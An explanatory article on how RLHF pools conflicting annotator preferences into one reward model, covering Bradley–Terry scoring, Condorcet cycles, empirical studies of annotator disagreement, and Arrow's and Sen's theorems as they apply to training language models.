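# Indecision and incoherent objectives when an AI is trained to satisfy everyone's preferences at once

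## How an AI system is trained on many people's preferences

Preference aggregation combines many people's judgements into one. Elections do this with votes. AI developers do it when they ask a group of people which of a model's answers are better, train the model on the replies, and give every user the same model. Those people disagree, so the training procedure must contain a rule for turning conflicting opinions into a single target, whether or not anyone chose that rule deliberately. This can fail if the opinions conflict so much that no single target fits them, or if they cancel out and leave a target that favours no answer over another.

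Developers usually train a language model on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and developers then adjust it in a stage called post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised September 2026) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside instruction fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits problems whose answers a program can check. Disagreement between people mostly affects RLHF, because how long, blunt or cautious an answer should be depends on who is reading it, unlike whether a sum is right.

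### From comparisons to scores

Annotators are the people whose judgements of model outputs serve as training data. In the simplest arrangement, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Another language model can also make this choice by following written principles. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected human judgements for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Each pair of responses in a ranking counts as one comparison, so a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.

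In the standard formulation, each comparison is recorded as a prompt x, the winning response y⁺ and the losing response y⁻. The record does not identify the annotator.

Developers then fit a reward model, a learned function r(x, y) that gives each response to a prompt a single score. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. To connect scores with choices, they assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that y beats y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

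P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over all comparisons:

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

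If the reward model already scores the winner of a comparison 2 points above the loser, that comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the winner 2 points below the loser, the comparison adds about 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the scores mostly in response to comparisons where the model scores the loser well above the winner.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

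### From scores to a trained model

The model in training is the policy, π, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It usually starts as a copy of the reference policy, π_ref, which is the model before preference training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, write the objective as reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy. For a single prompt, the policy should maximise

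E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and training averages this over prompts. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is the sum, over all responses, of π(y | x) × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β is the tilt strength: a large β makes departures cheap and pushes the policy hard towards high reward. (Many papers, InstructGPT's among them, multiply the KL term by β instead, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.)

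The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments. It was trained on responses typical of earlier versions of the language model, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike them. Without the penalty, training the policy to maximize the score would soon lead it to produce text that the reward model can't score reliably.

This objective has an exact solution. Let Z(x) be the sum over all responses of π_ref(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)), and define a candidate policy

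π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective and collecting the logarithms gives

(1/β) × [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_opt)]

The first term does not depend on π. The second can never push the total up, and it vanishes only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the optimum. Leaving out the normalising constant:

policy ∝ reference policy × exp(β × reward)

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal chances and their rewards differ by 1. The optimal policy produces the higher-scoring response about 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 148 times as often at β = 5. Halpern and colleagues therefore warn that an error that looks minor in the reward model can become large in the policy. If the rewards are equal, the two responses remain equally likely at every value of β.

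Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too many to compute, so developers use reinforcement learning to approach the optimum. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make higher-scoring responses more likely.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO uses the closed-form optimum to rewrite each reward difference in terms of the policy and the reference policy. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, under the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

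### Noise and conflict

The formulas contain one reward function and no variable for the annotator. This made sense when the data came from one person. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on learning rewards from comparisons, assumed a single human overseer. One person may well judge the same pair differently on two occasions, and the Bradley–Terry probabilities allow for this.

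Developers then applied the formula to data from many people. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) points out that RLHF methods assume a ground-truth reward which the preferences reflect "up to noise". Under that assumption, annotators are interchangeable, and a dissenting label is an error that developers can average out by collecting more labels.

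Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers, and 80 choose X while 20 choose Y. The loss is lowest when X's score exceeds Y's by log(80/20), about 1.39. This split could arise because all 100 annotators prefer X but each had a one-in-five chance of choosing Y by mistake, or because 80 firmly want X and 20 firmly want Y. The loss depends only on the counts, so training produces the same scores in both cases. But if the disagreement is real, a fifth of the population gets the answer they consider worse every time, and a million more labels would only make the estimate of 80 per cent more precise.

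Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for the missing information, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers are high-income students, who would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, and the students who need the grant to afford college lose a great deal, even though nobody mislabelled anything. The paper also identifies the voting rule that fitted scores follow in such cases, the Borda count.

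InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, but that rate alone is not enough to tell how much of their disagreement came from conflicting preferences. A test by Ouyang and colleagues gives a better clue. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent, against 72.4 per cent for contractors whose labels were in the training data. The small gap suggests that the contractors largely shared a standard. This is weak evidence about people in general, because OpenAI had selected the contractors partly for agreement with its own researchers. Most comparisons were also labelled by only one contractor, so the training data could rarely contain two people's conflicting judgements of the same pair.

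In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two data sets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause each. The length of the responses contributed to 38 per cent of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent in the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14 and 24 per cent.

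So the noise assumption looks wrong for most of these cases, but the conflicts are often about mundane matters. Refusals on safety grounds appeared in 16 per cent of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample, while length, formatting and unclear prompts came up constantly. Some of these disputes would presumably vanish if the user had said what kind of answer they wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, where several responses are valid under different intentions. A reward model given only the prompt still has to give each of those responses a single score. Conflicting labels can also teach it to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format, which tended to happen in initial experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on building reward models, when the training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences.

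Disagreement among annotators does not by itself prove that people want different things, because some annotators may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no settled opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording. Using two data sets of human feedback, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Annotators may also interpret the same word differently. If "helpful" means informative to one and emotionally supportive to another, they need a clearer instruction rather than a different voting rule. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly better and clearly worse responses probably reflect stable preferences. Their doubts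 apply to abstract and value-laden questions, which are also the ones where conflict matters most.

Treating dissent as noise is not always a mistake. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that it depends on the annotators' role. If their job is to apply the designers' own standard to cases the designers have no time for, a label that departs from that standard is an error. If they are a sample of the public, the departure is part of what the developer set out to learn, or a claim that the developer has some duty to respect. This distinction seems right, and it means the difficulty arises when developers claim to serve everyone. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups, so the dissenters who drop out are not a random selection. Ouyang and colleagues conceded in 2022 that no one can train a system aligned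 to everyone's preferences at once.

### Incoherent objectives and indecision

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, sets noise aside to study conflict between preferences. It starts from a preference profile, which lists every annotator's ranking of the same set of responses. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes it as a group of voters, a set of alternatives and one preference order per voter. A profile contains the order of each person's preferences but not their strength. Real training data hold only scattered pieces of a profile, because each annotator judges a small number of pairs. The complete profile is still the right place to start, because a failure there cannot be due to missing data.

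An incoherent objective is a pooled preference that no assignment of scores can reproduce. If the pooled preference puts X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, the scores would have to satisfy r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X), which is impossible. Scores also can't reproduce a pooled preference that puts X above Y and Y above X. A reward model fitted to such a pool will still output scores, but for at least one pair they must reverse the pooled preference or give both options the same score.

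An objective is indecisive when it leaves options unranked or scores them equally, which gives training no direction. Its rankings need not conflict. If every response to a prompt has the same score, the closed-form optimum is the reference policy itself at any tilt strength, so the annotators' work has no effect. If the objective doesn't rank the responses at all, something else must determine the choice, such as a default or a tie-breaking rule. Fixing an indecisive objective requires adding rankings, whereas an incoherent one must lose some before any set of scores can fit it.

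Take a user who asks whether their elderly father should stop driving. The model can give one of three responses. Response A recommends an answer. Response B sets out the considerations on both sides and leaves the decision to the family. Response C declines to advise and refers the father to a doctor. Three annotators rank them:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
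| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A sensible person could hold any of these rankings. Annotator 1 wants as much help as possible. Annotator 2 thinks the family should decide, and least of all wants a machine to decide for them. Annotator 3 would leave the matter to a doctor but, failing that, prefers a straight recommendation to a list of considerations. Suppose all three have thought about it and would each repeat their ranking next week, so the disagreement comes from conflicting preferences rather than noise.

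Indecision, as defined above, is a property of the training objective, so responses B and C are not cases of it even though they avoid a recommendation. An objective that scores B well above A and C gives training a clear direction, towards balanced answers. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and they suspected that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility.

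## How consistent annotators produce a cyclic objective

An obvious way to pool the three annotators' rankings of the driving answers is to take the responses two at a time and go with the majority. Each ranking fixes how its owner votes on each pair:

| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Annotators 1 and 3 | Annotator 2 | A wins 2 to 1 |
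| B against C | Annotators 1 and 2 | Annotator 3 | B wins 2 to 1 |
| C against A | Annotators 2 and 3 | Annotator 1 | C wins 2 to 1 |

The group prefers a recommendation to a list of considerations, the list to a referral, and the referral to a recommendation. No member of the group holds that view. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and a Condorcet cycle is a set of majority preferences that runs in a circle in this way. (Kenneth Arrow later generalised the problem well beyond majority voting.)

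The cycle arises because the majority is a different pair of people each time. Annotators 1 and 3 put A above B, while annotators 1 and 2 put B above C. Only annotator 1 belongs to both majorities, so only annotator 1 must put A above C. In general, if a share p of annotators prefers A to B and a share q prefers B to C, the share that must prefer A to C is only p + q − 1. When p and q are both two thirds, this share is one third, and the other two thirds of annotators can prefer C to A.

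A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a three-way cycle, so those majorities average at most two thirds of the votes. The driving example reaches that maximum. A three-way cycle therefore can't occur where more than two thirds of the annotators agree on every pair.

Whichever response the model learns to give, two of the three annotators would prefer the same alternative. Suppose a developer looks for the best response by comparing two responses and then comparing the winner with the third. If the developer starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If the developer starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. The response left out of the first comparison always wins, so the outcome depends on the order of the comparisons.

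### When scores can represent a majority

Scores can reproduce these majorities only if the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) are all positive. But the three differences always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 2-to-1 split corresponds to a difference of log 2, about 0.69, so matching all three splits would require a total of about 2.08.

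A more flexible link between scores and choices would not help. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) drop the Bradley–Terry formula and require only that the majority's choice in each pair get the higher score. Assuming that no pair ties exactly, which always holds when an odd number of annotators rank everything, they prove that such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

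The sum of differences shows why no scores can fit a cycle. Without a cycle, scores always exist. If we start from any response and keep moving to one that beats it, we never return to an earlier response, so we must eventually reach one that nothing beats. Since there are no ties, that response beats every other, which makes it a Condorcet winner. We give it the top score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

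Cycles can be found by checking only groups of three options, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats W. If Y beats W, then W, X and Y form a cycle. If W beats Y, then W, Y and Z form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle.

The theorem is about whether suitable scores exist. Even when they do, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss may not find them. A group can also have a favourite response despite a cycle. Suppose all three annotators rank first a response D that asks about the father's eyesight and recent accidents before recommending anything. The majorities among A, B and C still form a cycle, so no reward model can represent all of them, but a policy that produces D satisfies everyone. A cycle is damaging when it is at the top, where no response beats all the others. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there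 must be a cycle, by the same path argument.

### How likely a cycle is

How often consistent annotators produce a cycle depends on how their rankings vary. Impartial culture, a standard assumption in social choice theory, treats every ranking as equally likely and each annotator's ranking as independent of the others. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so three annotators can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle arises when the annotators hold ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, which can happen in six ways, or the reversed rankings CBA, ACB and BAC, which can happen in six more. That makes 12 cyclic combinations out of 216, or 5.6 per cent. The figure rises towards 8.8 per cent as the number of annotators grows.

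Liu and colleagues report a similar number for a different quantity. They randomly varied the share of a population holding each of the six rankings, and about 6 per cent of these mixes produced a cycle.

Adding responses increases the number of cycles much more than adding annotators does, because the number of trios of responses grows quickly. Four responses contain 4 trios and nine contain 84. If three annotators ranked nine responses at random, between four and five of the trios would be cyclic on average.

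For three or more annotators under impartial culture, Liu and colleagues prove that

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂ n)

where n is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A rough argument for three annotators shows where the exponential comes from. Divide the responses into n/3 separate trios. Random rankings order each trio independently of the others, so the chance that none of these trios is cyclic is (17/18)^(n/3). That comes to 56 per cent for 30 responses and 0.3 per cent for 300. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is lower still, since this count ignores every trio that straddles two groups.

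The bound also holds, with different constants, under the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. An annotator's first choice is response i with probability λᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. The annotator then picks a second choice from the remaining responses by the same rule, and continues until every response is ranked. A response with weight 2 ranks above a response with weight 1 in two thirds of the rankings, and equal weights give impartial culture. The proof requires all the weights to lie between two fixed positive limits.

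A Condorcet winner becomes correspondingly rare. With m annotators, the probability that one exists shrinks like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For three annotators this is n^(−1/2), so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely. For five annotators it is n^(−2/3), and for any even number n^(−1). Sauermann had proved the rate in 2022 for odd numbers of annotators under impartial culture. Liu and colleagues extended it to the Luce model, and showed that the probability still tends to zero when a limited minority of the annotators have arbitrary preferences. They take this as a point in favour of policies that randomise among responses.

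They also conclude that a reward model will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately. The mathematics doesn't support a conclusion this strong. The proofs keep the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows without limit, and a single cyclic trio among thousands of responses counts as a failure. The limits on the weights also mean that no response is ever more than a fixed factor better than another, so every new response has a real chance of being preferred to the best one so far. This is a strong assumption, because most possible replies to a real prompt are rambling or wrong, and annotators would mostly agree in rejecting them.

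The larger difficulty is that recruiting more annotators would remove the cycles in the Luce model. Across the whole population, response i ranks above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score. The majority therefore prefers whichever response has the larger weight, so majority preferences can't form a cycle unless weights are equal. The cycles come from chance variation in who is on a small panel. In the driving example, by contrast, if a third of the population holds each of the three rankings, the cycle remains even in a survey of a million people. The Luce results therefore apply to a developer who wants to satisfy one fixed panel, but whether the public's preferences are cyclic is an empirical question.

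### Elections and benchmarks

Elections provide the most data. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, a paper proposing a new voting method, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Elections | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| American elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
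| Polls on a free internet voting service | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Both American exceptions were cycles that included a very close pairwise result. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race, one candidate in the cycle beat another by 15 votes. In a 2022 Oakland school board race, the narrowest margin was 46 votes.

The internet polls resemble annotation more than the public elections do. Polls with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, while the American elections averaged five candidates and about 70,000 voters. Size seems to account for much of the gap. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, analysed 10,354 of its polls and found no Condorcet winner in 17 per cent of those with at least ten votes, but in only 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. Small panels produce more accidental cycles and more exact ties, which can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even when there is no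 cycle.

The data in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) can be used to roughly separate ties from cycles. The study also counts results from the Tour de France and Formula 1 as elections. Of all its elections, 86 per cent had a Condorcet winner. In another 8 per cent, an option tied with at least one rival but lost to none. In the remaining 6 per cent or so, every option lost to some other, which is possible only if there is a cycle. Among rankings of cities, that share was about 35 per cent. These figures don't include cycles among options ranked below a winner.

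Political elections may avoid cycles because voters roughly agree on how the candidates are ordered, for example from left to right. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majorities based on such preferences never form a cycle. Among any three options, the middle one is then never anybody's last choice. In the driving example each response is somebody's last choice, so no ordering of the responses makes every annotator's preferences single-peaked. If the responses are ordered from most to least directive (A, B, C), annotator 3 is the exception, because they rank C first, A second and B last. Had they ranked the responses C, B, A, response B would have beaten both of the others by 2 to 1.

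Annotators who disagree only about length probably have single-peaked preferences, since a person who wants a short answer will usually prefer a medium one to a long one. Length was one of the most common sources of disagreement in the annotation data described earlier. Cycles become more plausible when annotators differ in how they trade length off against caution or tone.

Benchmarks for language models involve trade-offs of this sort. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied results on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and treated each evaluation metric as a voter that ranks the models. On formal logic, three metrics ranked three models as follows:

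| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time taken | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of three metrics. This cycle has the same structure as the driving example. The researchers searched over sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

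The voters here are criteria rather than people, and the 51 out of 57 counts subjects with at least one cycle, not how often cycles occur. Three random rankings of the benchmark's 23 models would make about 98 of the 1,771 possible trios cyclic, so it is easy to find at least one cycle in a subject. Gordienko and colleagues also found a good deal of order in the rankings, which were single-peaked in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that they tested.

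### Cycles in preference data

A limited search of the literature found no good published measurement of how often the majority preferences of human annotators form cycles, though it may have missed one. Measuring this would require several people to judge all three pairs from the same three responses. Most comparisons in InstructGPT's data were judged by only one contractor, and comparisons drawn from one person's ranking are always consistent, so the data would rarely have revealed a cycle even if the contractors' majority preferences contained many.

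The 73 per cent agreement among those contractors gives a little indirect evidence about cycles. An 84-to-16 split on every pair would produce that rate, and the two-thirds ceiling would then rule cycles out. Real pairs vary, so any cycles would have to involve pairs that divided the contractors much more than the average pair did.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human judgements of long answers to questions, but it tests for cycles only in the choices of language models acting as judges. Excluding trios of answers in which the first choices had already ruled out a cycle, GPT-4o's choices were cyclic 4.7 per cent of the time, Llama 4's 12.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5's 15.3 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all three.

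A cycle in one judge's choices may have a cause similar to that of a Condorcet cycle, though it is not one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's choices can mix several internally consistent orderings, so the cycles need not be arbitrary noise. A person might also mix orderings if one pair of responses made them think of honesty and the next made them think of helpfulness. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a test set built on this idea by searching existing ratings for trios in which, for instance, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. Such trios show that a judge who switched criteria between pairs could produce a cycle from ordinary ratings, but they are not evidence that annotators actually switch.

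### How labelling errors create and hide cycles

The results on cycles assume that each annotator has a fixed ranking. Ghafouri and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. In PRISM, a data set of people's ratings of model replies, they found 683 cases in which the same annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20 per cent of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale up to 100. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers did not measure cycles, so any effect of this inconsistency on cycles is an inference.

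If everyone really prefers A to B and B to C, but each label has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, 16 per cent of trios will look cyclic with one label per pair. Taking a majority vote reduces this to 9 per cent with three labels per pair and 2 per cent with nine. If annotators have no preference and answer at random, a quarter of trios will look cyclic, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. This is far more than random but consistent rankings produce.

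The same errors can hide a real cycle. If the three annotators in the driving example each mislabel one comparison in five, each majority is correct about 70 per cent of the time, and all three majorities are correct only 35 per cent of the time. A developer who finds a cycle can test its cause by collecting more labels on that trio, which tends to remove a cycle caused by mistakes and make one caused by conflicting preferences clearer.

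These calculations assume that errors are independent, but real errors may be correlated. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. If unreliable annotators err in the same direction, their labels will pull the majorities towards one shared ordering, which could hide a cycle among the people who had thought about the question. Collecting more labels from the same pool of annotators would not correct this bias.

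Developers also remove cycles deliberately. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes human preferences as often intransitive, and its curation process checks for cycles among labels on similar prompts and responses. When a cycle contradicts a reference reward model aligned with human judgements, the process corrects the labels or gives them less weight. This step is liable to remove genuine conflicts along with mistakes, so a low rate of cycles in the finished data would be weak evidence that the annotators' preferences contained few.

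## What Arrow's theorem and its relatives rule out

Majority voting fails on the driving example, but a developer could pool the three rankings in many other ways. They could weight annotators unequally, award points for each place in a ranking, or eliminate the least popular response and count again. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that covers all such rules. He listed conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that, with three or more options, no rule meets them all.

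### Arrow's conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states five conditions in the form that is now standard. With annotators as the voters and responses as the candidates, they are:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible preference profile |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
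| Weak Pareto (unanimity) | If every annotator prefers X to Y, the pooled ranking puts X above Y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The pooled ranking of X and Y depends only on how annotators rank X against Y |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no annotator whose preferences prevail in every profile, whatever the others want |

Arrow wanted an unrestricted domain because people usually have to choose a rule before they know what everyone's preferences are. Developers likewise write the training code before the labels arrive, then run the same code on every prompt. If annotators may declare ties, each can rank three responses in 13 ways, so a rule for three annotators must handle 13³ = 2,197 profiles.

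A reward model always meets Arrow's ordering condition, because a ranking by score can't contain a cycle. So if a training process that produces a reward model breaks one of Arrow's conditions, it must break one of the others.

Independence is the hardest condition to interpret. Suppose annotators have compared the recommendation (A) with the list of considerations (B), and some then change their minds about the referral (C). Under independence, this can't affect the pooled order of A and B. The word "irrelevant" in the condition's full name, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is misleading because the condition excludes any third option, including ones that seem to matter. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objected that in the 2000 US presidential election, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were surely relevant to whether they collectively preferred Gore to Bush. The Stanford Encyclopedia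 of Philosophy says that people have written surprisingly little to justify the condition.

Majority voting satisfies every condition except social ordering.

### Why the conditions conflict

The usual proof of Arrow's theorem relies on groups of annotators who can force a result. A group is decisive over X against Y if the pooled ranking puts X above Y whenever every member of the group does, regardless of how everyone else ranks them. By the unanimity condition, the full set of annotators is decisive over every pair. The proof then shows that smaller and smaller groups must also have this power, down to a single annotator.

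**A group that is decisive over one pair is decisive over every pair.** Suppose a group is decisive over A against B, meaning that the pooled ranking puts A above B whenever all its members do, even if everyone outside the group prefers B. Suppose also that the members rank the responses A, B, C, while everyone outside puts B above both A and C. The pooled ranking puts A above B because the group is decisive, and B above C because everyone agrees on that, so it must put A above C. This holds however the outsiders rank A against C, and by independence no other feature of the profile can affect that pair. The group is therefore decisive over A against C. If the members instead rank C, A, B and the outsiders put A below both B and C, the same reasoning makes the group decisive over C against B. Repeating the argument from each new pair eventually covers all of them.

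**A decisive group contains a smaller one.** Any decisive group of two or more can be split into two parts. Suppose one part has annotator 1's ranking from the driving example (A, B, C), the other part has annotator 2's (B, C, A), and everyone outside the group has annotator 3's (C, A, B). The whole group prefers B to C, so the pooled ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, it agrees with only the part that ranks A first, since everyone else prefers C to A. Otherwise C ranks at least as high as A, so B ranks above A, which only the part that ranks B first prefers. In either case, a smaller group has won on one pair against everyone else. By independence, it wins whenever opinion on that pair divides the same way, and the spreading argument then makes it decisive over every pair.

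Since the number of annotators is finite, repeating the split ends with a single decisive annotator, whom the non-dictatorship condition forbids.

This proof relies mainly on the Condorcet cycle. Any strict ranking of the three driving responses must side with a minority on at least one pair. Doing so once would do little harm, but independence requires the rule to side with the same people on that pair in every profile where opinion on it divides the same way.

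In Arrow's theorem, a "dictator" is someone whose strict preferences would prevail in every possible profile. An annotator whose choices match the finished reward model on every pair in one data set is not necessarily a dictator, since they may have been in the majority each time.

### Sen's paradox and the claim that alignment is impossible

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem and a related theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. He concluded that no unique voting rule can align a model democratically, and that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". He recommended that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for specific groups of users.

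Mishra shows that the choice of voting rule matters with a population in which 30 per cent hold annotator 1's ranking from the driving example, 45 per cent annotator 2's and 25 per cent annotator 3's. B wins if the rule picks the response with the most first places. If the response with the fewest first places drops out and its votes go to its supporters' next choice, C drops out and A beats B by 55 to 45. (Mishra attributes each result to the other rule, apparently by mistake.) Majority preferences also form a cycle, since A beats B, B beats C by 75 to 25 and C beats A by 70 to 30.

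Arrow proved that no rule meets all his conditions. His theorem doesn't address how many rules would be acceptable if we relaxed them. Two developers with identical labels could train different models, which is a good argument for disclosure, but that argument doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem. For a choice between two options, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters equally, treats options equally and responds positively to changes in votes. The difficulty starts when a developer combines the results for different pairs.

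Sen's theorem, from 1970, concerns personal freedom. His condition of minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options, typically a pair that differs only in something private to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains it through Sen's story of two people and a scandalous novel. A similar case can arise with a chatbot. Suppose a model can give blunt criticism to at most one of two users, Lena and Paul:

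| Option | Lena's ranking | Paul's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| X: the model is blunt with Paul only | First | Second |
| Y: the model is blunt with Lena only | Second | Third |
| Z: the model is blunt with neither | Third | First |

Lena likes bluntness and thinks Paul needs it even more than she does. Paul dislikes it, but he would rather put up with it himself than have Lena pick up the habit. Options Y and Z differ only in how the model treats Lena, so she decides, and Y ranks above Z. Options X and Z differ only in how it treats Paul, so he decides, and Z ranks above X. Both prefer X to Y, so unanimity puts X above Y, which completes a cycle. Sen proved, without using independence, that no rule that respects both unanimity and minimal liberalism can avoid cycles in every profile.

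Mishra's illustration, about statements on a political party, doesn't produce this conflict. One annotator ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Both prefer output 3 to output 1, and Mishra gives the second annotator the final say on both pairs he discusses, so choosing output 2 violates neither unanimity nor anyone's rights. Sen's theorem is sound despite this error in the illustration.

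Mishra's inference from the theorem is the larger problem. The paradox arises because Lena and Paul each care about how the model treats the other. If the developer gives each of them a setting for bluntness, Lena turns it on, Paul leaves it off, and the result is Y. Both would have preferred X, which is a real drawback, but each gets what they wanted in their own conversations. Mishra's example is a student who doesn't want to encounter language they consider racist. A setting could satisfy that student whatever other users prefer. If the developer instead gives everyone the same responses, the choice of response is not private to anyone, and the problem is ordinary disagreement rather than Sen's paradox.

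Mishra also claims that any system built with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". Neither theorem supports this, because they show only that every rule fails for some set of rankings, not that every rule fails for the rankings annotators actually have. Arrow later remarked that he had only proved that every system can work badly at times. If all the annotators share a ranking, a model trained on it can satisfy all of them. Even when three annotators rank three responses at random, majority voting rarely produces a cycle.

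A better version of Mishra's worry is that a developer applies the same rule to a very large number of prompts, each with its own profile, and should expect some failures if enough of those prompts are contested. If one in a hundred of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 comparison prompts had a troublesome profile, for example, there would be about 330 such prompts. But a model that disappoints people on some prompts is much less alarming than a proof that alignment is impossible.

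### Where preference training differs from an election

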